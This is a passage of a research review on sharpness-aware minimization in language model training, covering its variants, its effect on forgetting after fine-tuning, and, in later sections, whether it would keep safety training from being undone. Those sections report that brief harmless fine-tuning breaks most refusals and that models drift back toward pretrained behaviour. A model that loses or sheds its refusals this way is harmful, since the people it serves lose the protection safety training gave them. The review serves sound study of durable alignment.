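The gradient of the loss combines two things: how each score depends on the weights, and how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. Ordinary SAM computes both at the raised point. Functional-SAM computes only the first one there and keeps the prediction errors from the original weights. In the example, with ε as the uphill step, the two gradients are

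SAM: (p(w + ε) − 1)·f′(w + ε)

Functional-SAM: (p(w) − 1)·f′(w + ε)

The training program stores the prediction errors from its first pass, moves the weights uphill, runs the batch again, and sends the stored errors backward through the network. This takes about as much computation as ordinary SAM and requires changing only a few lines of code.

Preconditioned SAM instead rescales the uphill step, which in standard SAM doesn't use AdamW's separate step size for each weight. The rescaling uses the same running statistics as AdamW, so weights that usually have large gradients move less. Gradients often line up with the steepest directions of the logit part, and Singh and colleagues argue that smaller steps in those directions shift the balance toward the functional part.

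The two changes worked best together. These are the losses for the runs in which the amount of text grew with the model:

| Model size | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | failed | failed | 2.61 |

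The combined method beat AdamW at every size, but its lead in loss shrank from 0.06 to 0.02, and it still needs two gradients per step. The same computation would train AdamW on about twice as many tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW's loss was 3.08 after 1.3 billion tokens and 2.63 after roughly twenty times as many, an average drop of about 0.1 per doubling. Later doublings help less, but one more would probably have lowered the loss by more than 0.02. Even the improved versions of SAM are therefore hard to justify if the only goal is a good base model.

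### Why both findings can be right

The two groups mostly agree about base models. Watts and colleagues also found that SAM gave a higher pretraining loss in their smaller models and about the same loss in larger ones. The groups disagree about whether this matters, because Singh and colleagues judge the base model, while Watts and colleagues judge how much it retains after fine-tuning. An extra 0.02 in pretraining loss is a bad result if only the base model matters, but it is worth accepting if fine-tuning then raises the loss by 0.4 less, as happened with StarCoder in the 60M models with the longest pretraining.

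SAM also produced flatter models in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 10.6 with AdamW and 2.7 with SAM at 24 million parameters, and 9.3 and 3.4 at 118 million. The trace was 32% lower with SAM at both sizes. Singh and colleagues took this flatness as a sign that something was wrong, since the flatter models predicted text less well, whereas Watts and colleagues wanted flatter models.

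Singh and colleagues expected flatter models to fine-tune better but left testing this to future work. They tried pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero to save memory or computation. As they removed more weights, the models trained with sharpness-aware methods got worse more slowly than the AdamW model. Watts and colleagues didn't test pruning, so this is independent evidence that flatter language models tolerate changes to their weights. But it comes from a single simple demonstration, and pruning, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't teach a model anything new.

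Two differences in set-up also matter. The runs in the table used about 20 tokens per parameter, where overtraining has hardly begun, while Watts and colleagues used 100 to 3,200 and found the largest benefit at the high end. The smallest radius ρ that Singh and colleagues tried was 0.1, twice the 0.05 that Watts and colleagues used. Larger values quickly made the base model worse, and the best value for ordinary SAM appeared to be zero. A developer who tunes ρ for the lowest pretraining loss may therefore switch SAM off.

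### Is it the useful kind of flatness?

The logit finding is still a problem for Watts and colleagues because they used ordinary SAM, so their models could have become flatter partly by becoming overconfident. It is unclear whether flatness gained that way would protect them from forgetting.

Suppose the next token in some context is "the" 70% of the time and another token 30% of the time. One model gives "the" a probability of 0.7, which is ideal, and has an average loss of 0.611. An overconfident model gives it 0.8 and has an average loss of 0.639. The logit factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the first model and 0.16 for the second, so the second model's loss is flatter. Now suppose fine-tuning shifts the score of "the" by 1, up or down with equal chance.

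| Model | Loss before | Average loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (0.7) | 0.611 | 0.714 | 0.103 |
| Overconfident (0.8) | 0.639 | 0.719 | 0.080 |

The overconfident model's loss rises 22% less, yet it ends up slightly worse. Judged only by the rise, it would seem to have forgotten less. Milder overconfidence does help, but only very slightly (a model that starts at about 0.74 ends at 0.710).

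This is a good reason to compare models by their final loss, as the learning-forgetting frontier does. On StarCoder, the SAM model's final loss was about 0.4 lower than the AdamW model's, and it's hard to see how overconfidence alone could produce such a gap. The quantized 1-billion-parameter models also suggest that overconfidence isn't the whole explanation. SAM protected their GSM8K score, which depends on the tokens that the model writes. If SAM had only multiplied all the token scores by the same factor, the same tokens would still have ranked highest, and quantization should have changed their order about as often as before.

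Even so, none of Watts and colleagues' curvature measurements can rule out a contribution from overconfidence, because they all use the total curvature. In the 24-million-parameter AdamW model of Singh and colleagues, the logit part made up 97% of the Hessian's trace. But the logit part also contains f′, the slope of the score. Halving f′ cuts the logit part to a quarter without changing confidence, and that would be real protection, since the scores would change less when the weights move. So the fact that SAM works mainly through the logit part doesn't show how much of the reduction in curvature came from smaller slopes and how much from more extreme probabilities.

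Watts and colleagues could separate the two with a simple check. Dividing all of a model's scores by one number makes its probabilities less extreme without changing which token ranks first. They could choose the best number for each fine-tuned model and compare the losses again. If SAM still has an advantage, overconfidence isn't the cause.

Another useful test would be to fine-tune models pretrained with Functional-SAM, though the result is hard to predict. The preconditioned version lowered the trace by 45% at 24 million parameters, more than ordinary SAM did, but by only 15% at 118 million, less than half of SAM's reduction. It might therefore give a better base model but less protection against forgetting.

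### SAM with Muon

Most of this work uses AdamW, but several developers of frontier models have moved to Muon. For each layer's weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, which is also a matrix. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to about 1. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary update would mostly follow the first direction, while Muon moves about equally far along all three.

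Zhong and colleagues apply the same treatment to SAM's uphill step. They call the result a spectral perturbation because it limits the matrix's largest singular value instead of the step's total length. They tested it by training image classifiers. For a vision transformer, ordinary SAM raised accuracy on ImageNet from 75.0% to 80.0% with Muon and from 74.3% to 79.2% with AdamW. The spectral version reached 80.2% with Muon but only 78.7% with AdamW. So the uphill step seems to work best when it has the same form as the optimizer's own update, which was also the reasoning behind preconditioned SAM. They say that language models remain untested.

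Two other groups have since tried SAM with Muon on language models, with different results. Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and reported a lower validation loss with SAM than with Muon alone. One of their versions uses Muon's running average as the uphill direction, so it needs only one gradient per step. They did not fine-tune the model.

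Geetika and colleagues continued the pretraining of released models and found no such gain. On GPT-2, Muon with spectral SAM ended at a perplexity of 24.55, compared with 24.41 for Muon alone. Their other method, SOMA, needs less compute and matched Muon. The two studies differ in their uphill steps, data and starting weights, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

In the same GPT-2 models, a smaller rise in perplexity did not lead to a better final result. Quantization to 4 bits raised perplexity by 3.98% with Muon and 3.38% with spectral SAM, but both models ended at 23.87 because the SAM model started with higher perplexity.

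### A weak test of SAM with AdamW

Geetika and colleagues also combined ordinary SAM with AdamW, as Watts and colleagues did. These are the perplexities behind the 4-bit quantization results in the previous section:

| Model | Optimizer | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | AdamW | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% |
| Pythia-70M | SAM with AdamW | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | AdamW | 23.12 | 23.94 | 3.55% |
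| GPT-2, 124 million | SAM with AdamW | 23.12 | 23.94 | 3.58% |

Even the small gain on Pythia-70M is uncertain evidence for SAM. About half of the final 0.47 gap existed before quantization, and the SAM run used a learning rate about 40% higher than the AdamW run.

This result is only weak evidence against SAM, because the further training used less than 0.4 billion tokens. That is about 2% of the tokens Watts and colleagues used for late SAM in their 60M model, and less than 1% of the number used for it in OLMo-2-1B.

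The radius ρ was also very small. Geetika and colleagues chose the ρ that gave the lowest validation loss in short trial runs, which was 0.003 for GPT-2 and 0.0003 for Pythia-70M. Watts and colleagues used 0.05. The Pythia value was the smallest the search allowed, which fits the finding of Singh and colleagues that pretraining loss is lowest when the radius is close to zero. With radii this small, SAM could hardly have flattened these models.

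The study also tests forgetting, but it uses SAM only during fine-tuning. According to its description, every run starts from the same model, pretrained with AdamW, and only the fine-tuning optimizer changes. However, the tables list slightly different starting losses for different optimizers, which is hard to reconcile with a single starting model. The study combines SAM with Muon or plain gradient descent, but not with AdamW. The results therefore don't cover models pretrained with SAM.

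Among the Muon runs on GPT-2, the best sharpness-aware version reduced average forgetting by 16%, with almost all of the reduction coming after fine-tuning on code. On Pythia-70M, no version changed forgetting by more than about 1%. The choice between Muon and AdamW mattered much more. As described earlier, Muon caused more forgetting than AdamW on GPT-2, and the gap was even larger on Pythia-70M, where Muon caused 2.1 times as much.

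### Does fine-tuning with AdamW favor one side?

Liu, Wang and Zhang, who found that models forget less when pretraining and fine-tuning use the same optimizer, also offer an explanation. It starts from the same quadratic formula that Watts and colleagues use. For a single layer, they simplify it to

forgetting ∝ ½ · average of ‖ΔW·x‖²

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to the layer's weights and x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. A change does little harm if it hardly alters what the layer does with its usual inputs.

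The inputs a layer usually receives depend on the pretraining optimizer. In the GPT-2 models of Liu, Wang and Zhang, AdamW produced sparser inputs than Muon, with a few large entries and many small ones. AdamW's updates change every weight by a similar amount, which limits the change in a layer's output when its input is sparse. If each of the 100 weights in a row changes by 0.01, an input with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere changes the row's output by 0.1. An input with 100 entries of 1 has the same length but can change the output by as much as 1. Muon's limit on the change in output depends only on the input's length, so a sparser input of the same length doesn't lower it.

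Liu, Wang and Zhang prove that using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning is close to optimal, but only under strong assumptions about the inputs and for a simplified version of the two losses. Their experimental evidence is also limited. They pretrained only small GPT-2 models themselves. On Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with AdamW gave the best frontier, but they had no Muon-pretrained model of similar size to test the reverse.

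This is mostly reassuring for Watts and colleagues, who fine-tuned everything with AdamW, since their SAM runs also used AdamW for the updates. But Liu, Wang and Zhang did not test SAM, and the layers in their models may receive different inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that a large radius reduced the effective number of directions that the features use in a small image classifier.

Such a difference could make SAM look either worse or better than it is. If SAM makes the inputs sparser, AdamW suits its models especially well, and part of the benefit could disappear under fine-tuning with Muon. Fine-tuning both groups with several optimizers and keeping the best frontier for each base model would settle this.

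The choice of fine-tuning optimizer matters more in comparisons that include models pretrained with Muon, since fine-tuning everything with AdamW puts them at a disadvantage. But a mismatch between optimizers doesn't explain all of Muon's difficulties. Liu, Wang and Zhang also compared using Muon in both stages with using AdamW in both. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a lower loss on all three new datasets, including 3.20 versus 3.51 on mathematics. After fine-tuning, its frontier was clearly better on instructions, slightly better on code and slightly worse on mathematics.

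They suspect that Muon memorizes too readily. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of normal text and text with shuffled tokens, which a model can only memorize. Given 128 tokens of shuffled text from the training data, the Muon model reproduced the next token 65.0% of the time and the AdamW model 55.8%. On normal text, AdamW was slightly ahead, at 90.1% to Muon's 88.9%. Here too, the optimizer that gave the better base model lost some of its lead in fine-tuning, possibly for a reason unrelated to flatness.

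None of these studies repeats the central experiment of Watts and colleagues, which compared how much models forget when they are pretrained with and without SAM and then fine-tuned. Singh and colleagues came closest, because they pretrained matched models from scratch at several sizes and measured the curvature of some of them. Fine-tuning those models would show whether SAM's benefit appears with another group's code and data, and whether it exists at 20 tokens per parameter.

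## Would it also preserve behaviour learned after pretraining, such as safety training?

After pretraining, most developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a stage known as post-training. Other people may then fine-tune the released model. Watts and colleagues tested whether knowledge from pretraining survives one round of fine-tuning, but not whether behaviour learned in post-training survives a further round. There appears to be no published test of safety behaviour in models pretrained with SAM.

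A small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions for only 25 updates. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 7% to 64%, while its score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell only from 74.3 to 69.7. A method that preserves general knowledge may therefore do little to preserve refusals.

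### A different loss at different weights

Let w₁ be the weights after safety training and Δ the change that further fine-tuning makes to them. The quadratic formula for forgetting then becomes

L_safe(w₁ + Δ) − L_safe(w₁) ≈ ½·ΔᵀH_safe·Δ

where L_safe is the loss on the refusals the developer wants and H_safe is its Hessian at w₁. SAM lowered the curvature of the pretraining loss at the base model's weights. The formula needs the curvature of another loss, at weights the model reaches later.

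Suppose that, along some direction, the pretraining loss has a curvature of 0.1 and the refusal loss has a curvature of 50, and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in that direction. The pretraining loss rises by 0.0005 and the refusal loss by 0.25. Watts and colleagues would measure almost no forgetting here. The same argument applies to honesty and anything else a model learns mainly after pretraining.

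### Why the protection might carry over

The pretraining loss and the loss on safety behaviour depend on the same weights. If SAM makes a model's token scores less sensitive to weight changes in general, the scores of the words in a refusal should also shift less. If safety training moves the weights only slightly, they may stay in the flat region that SAM found.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, offer some support for this. They added random noise to the weights of released models and found that benchmark scores hardly changed until the noise passed a certain level, then collapsed. They call the region where scores hardly change a basin. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the basin for refusing harmful requests was as wide as the one for general language ability. They argue that fine-tuning preserves a behaviour if the weights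 stay inside its basin, so a wider basin should protect it better.

But in a Mistral model of similar size, the safety basin was much narrower than the general one, so a stable base doesn't guarantee stable refusals. Random noise is also a milder test than harmful fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for ten steps, the weights moved in a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly but mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

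### Why it might not

Post-training normally uses AdamW without SAM, which can move the weights to a sharper region of the loss. In Zhou, Wang and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, ordinary training after SAM removed much of the flatness that SAM had produced.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason for pessimism. (The lead author is not the Springer of the overtraining study.) Their theory makes three assumptions:

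- The curvature of the safety behaviour is concentrated in a few sharp directions.
- Fine-tuning on an unrelated task starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path toward them.

Under these assumptions, the distance moved along the sharp directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time t. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it is at least proportional to

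λ·γ²·t⁴

where λ is the curvature in the sharp directions and γ measures how strongly the path bends. If damage follows this formula, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. Even if SAM in pretraining somehow cut λ to a tenth, training for 1.8 times as long would cancel the benefit.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls this kind of damage inevitable, but that conclusion follows only where all three assumptions hold. Experiments on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters supported the first assumption. Springer, Lee and colleagues did not measure the bending because doing so takes too much computation.

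Guo and colleagues also found that the curvature for refusals is concentrated in a few directions, but they disagree about how sharp those directions are. In most layers of their model, safety training lowered the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a set of science questions. This fine-tuning broke the refusals even though the loss had looked flat around them.

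Some of that flatness may have been spurious, caused by overconfidence. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. In the one-weight model from the previous section, this is (1 − p)²·f′², where p is the probability of the right token and f′ is the slope of the score. If safety training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the estimate falls a hundredfold with no change in f′.

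A more serious problem is that SAM in pretraining would mostly protect the knowledge behind a refusal, which seems to survive fine-tuning anyway. After the 100 harmless examples had broken the refusals, Guo and colleagues restored the refusals completely with ten safety examples. In a Llama model with extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut compliance with harmful requests from 60% to 2%. The model could apparently still recognize a harmful request but no longer acted on that recognition.

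### A stable base can keep bad habits too

Pretraining text contains insults, dangerous instructions and bad advice, and SAM flattens the loss on all of it. A base model that forgets less may therefore also keep behaviours that safety training is meant to remove.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tendency of fine-tuned models to return to their pretrained behaviour, which it calls elasticity. Its theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. It predicts that when the model is trained on a little new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as fast. In the paper's experiments, the tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

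The theory treats the datasets as if the model learned them all together, so it leaves out both the order of training and the flatness of the loss, and we can't use it to predict whether SAM would strengthen the pull back to pretrained behaviour. Its prediction that more deeply aligned models revert faster also looks doubtful for harmless fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues did find this pattern, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains by those models' greater distance from the stable pretrained state. But when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, the version previously trained on about 10,000 safety examples complied with 60% of harmful requests, compared with 86% for the version trained on 256.

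### What equal fine-tuning loss leaves open

If SAM makes a model more stable, the model might also be slower to learn new behaviour, including safe behaviour. The comparisons at equal fine-tuning loss partly address this concern, since they include Tülu-3, a dataset with some safety examples.

But these results show only that a SAM model can learn as much when the learning rate is well chosen. It might still learn less from the same number of examples at the same learning rate. Few of the tokens in Tülu-3 relate to refusals, so two models with equal loss on it could still refuse different shares of harmful requests.

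Even equal refusal rates wouldn't settle the matter, because two models can behave alike after post-training and then forget at different speeds.

### Early data exposure

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) showed this with three stages of training in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. Some of them also worked on the SAM study. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, then post-trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about music. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on 200 million tokens of chemistry text and measured how much the loss on music had risen.

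The models differed in how much of the music text was mixed into their pretraining web text: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Post-training continued until the music loss stopped improving, and at that point all the models were almost equally good at music. After the chemistry stage, the models pretrained on more of the music text had forgotten less of what they had learned about music.

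This could be because the exposed models saw the music text more often. So Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which every model saw each piece of music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving some of that text into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage.

They explain the result with a two-layer linear network, in which post-training can strengthen features formed during pretraining but can't create new ones. Without early exposure, the model has no features specific to music, so it learns music by changing features it also uses for other text. Fine-tuning on chemistry then changes those features again. With early exposure, some of what the model learned about music is stored in features that chemistry text never activates, so fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't change them.

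At 1 billion parameters, early exposure again helped models retain music, as well as the Tülu-3 instruction data. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, it did not noticeably improve the tradeoff between retaining the instruction data and learning the new task. A test on the much larger OLMo-2-7B fits the general pattern. After fine-tuning on chemistry, its instruction-tuned version had forgotten examples that the base model already predicted well only about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, even when it had learned both equally well.

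These experiments show that a choice made in pretraining can affect how long behaviour learned later lasts, and that a test straight after post-training can miss the effect. They did not test the effect of flatness, because all of the models were trained with AdamW, and they did not measure refusals.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found something similar with refusals, though they changed the safety data and not the pretraining. They trained Mistral-7B on either one fixed refusal sentence or answers that explain what is wrong with each request. In one pair of runs, further fine-tuning raised the share of test prompts that got harmful answers from 15.7% to 85.2% for the model trained on the fixed sentence, and from 15.4% to 74.2% for the one trained on explanations. The second model kept more of its safety training, but both lost most of it.

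### Applying SAM to the behaviour that should last

The most direct way to make refusals last would be to use SAM on the refusal loss during safety training. Researchers already do something similar in machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. A little further training can often bring that knowledge back.

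*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses SAM to make the removal of knowledge last, and *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the idea to false descriptions produced by models that handle both images and text. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) uses SAM both to keep knowledge and to remove it. For knowledge the model should keep, the method works like ordinary SAM. For knowledge it should lose, the method searches for the nearby weights where that knowledge would be easiest to recover and raises the loss there. Once the model has forgotten enough, the method stops training it to forget.

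Choi and colleagues report that their method balances removing knowledge and keeping general ability better than earlier sharpness-aware methods. They warn that a model that resists small weight changes may still be vulnerable to attempts to recover the removed knowledge. The same caution applies to refusals, because even harmless fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond SAM's radius.

Guo and colleagues tried a variant of SAM one stage later, during the harmless fine-tuning itself. It reduced the loss of refusals after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but in most of their models it helped less after 5,000.

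### The experiment that is missing

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, provide a useful template for testing whether safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and added safety material, such as refusals and rewritten harmful web pages, from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60% or never. They tested each model before instruction tuning, after it, and again after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. With ordinary text generation, the models given safety material after 20% of the tokens were the safest after the final fine-tuning.

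The same three tests would also work for comparing optimizers. A research team could start from the two versions of OLMo-2-1B that Watts and colleagues mid-trained, one with AdamW and one with SAM, to avoid repeating the most compute-intensive step. They would give both versions the same safety training, once with AdamW and once with SAM, to produce four models. Before running the tests, they would adjust the amount of safety training until all four refused the same share of harmful requests and answered the same share of harmless ones. The number of examples each model needed would show whether a flatter base model learns safe behaviour more slowly.

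The team would then fine-tune all four models on harmless data at many learning rates and compare their refusals at equal fine-tuning loss. If the model with SAM only in mid-training kept more refusals than the one with AdamW throughout, SAM's protection would extend to behaviour learned later. If only the models with SAM in safety training did better, developers should use it there instead. The team would need several random seeds, because a few dozen updates can change refusal rates so much. They should also test a behaviour that safety training was supposed to remove, such as continuing a toxic passage, to see whether the flatter base makes it more likely to return.
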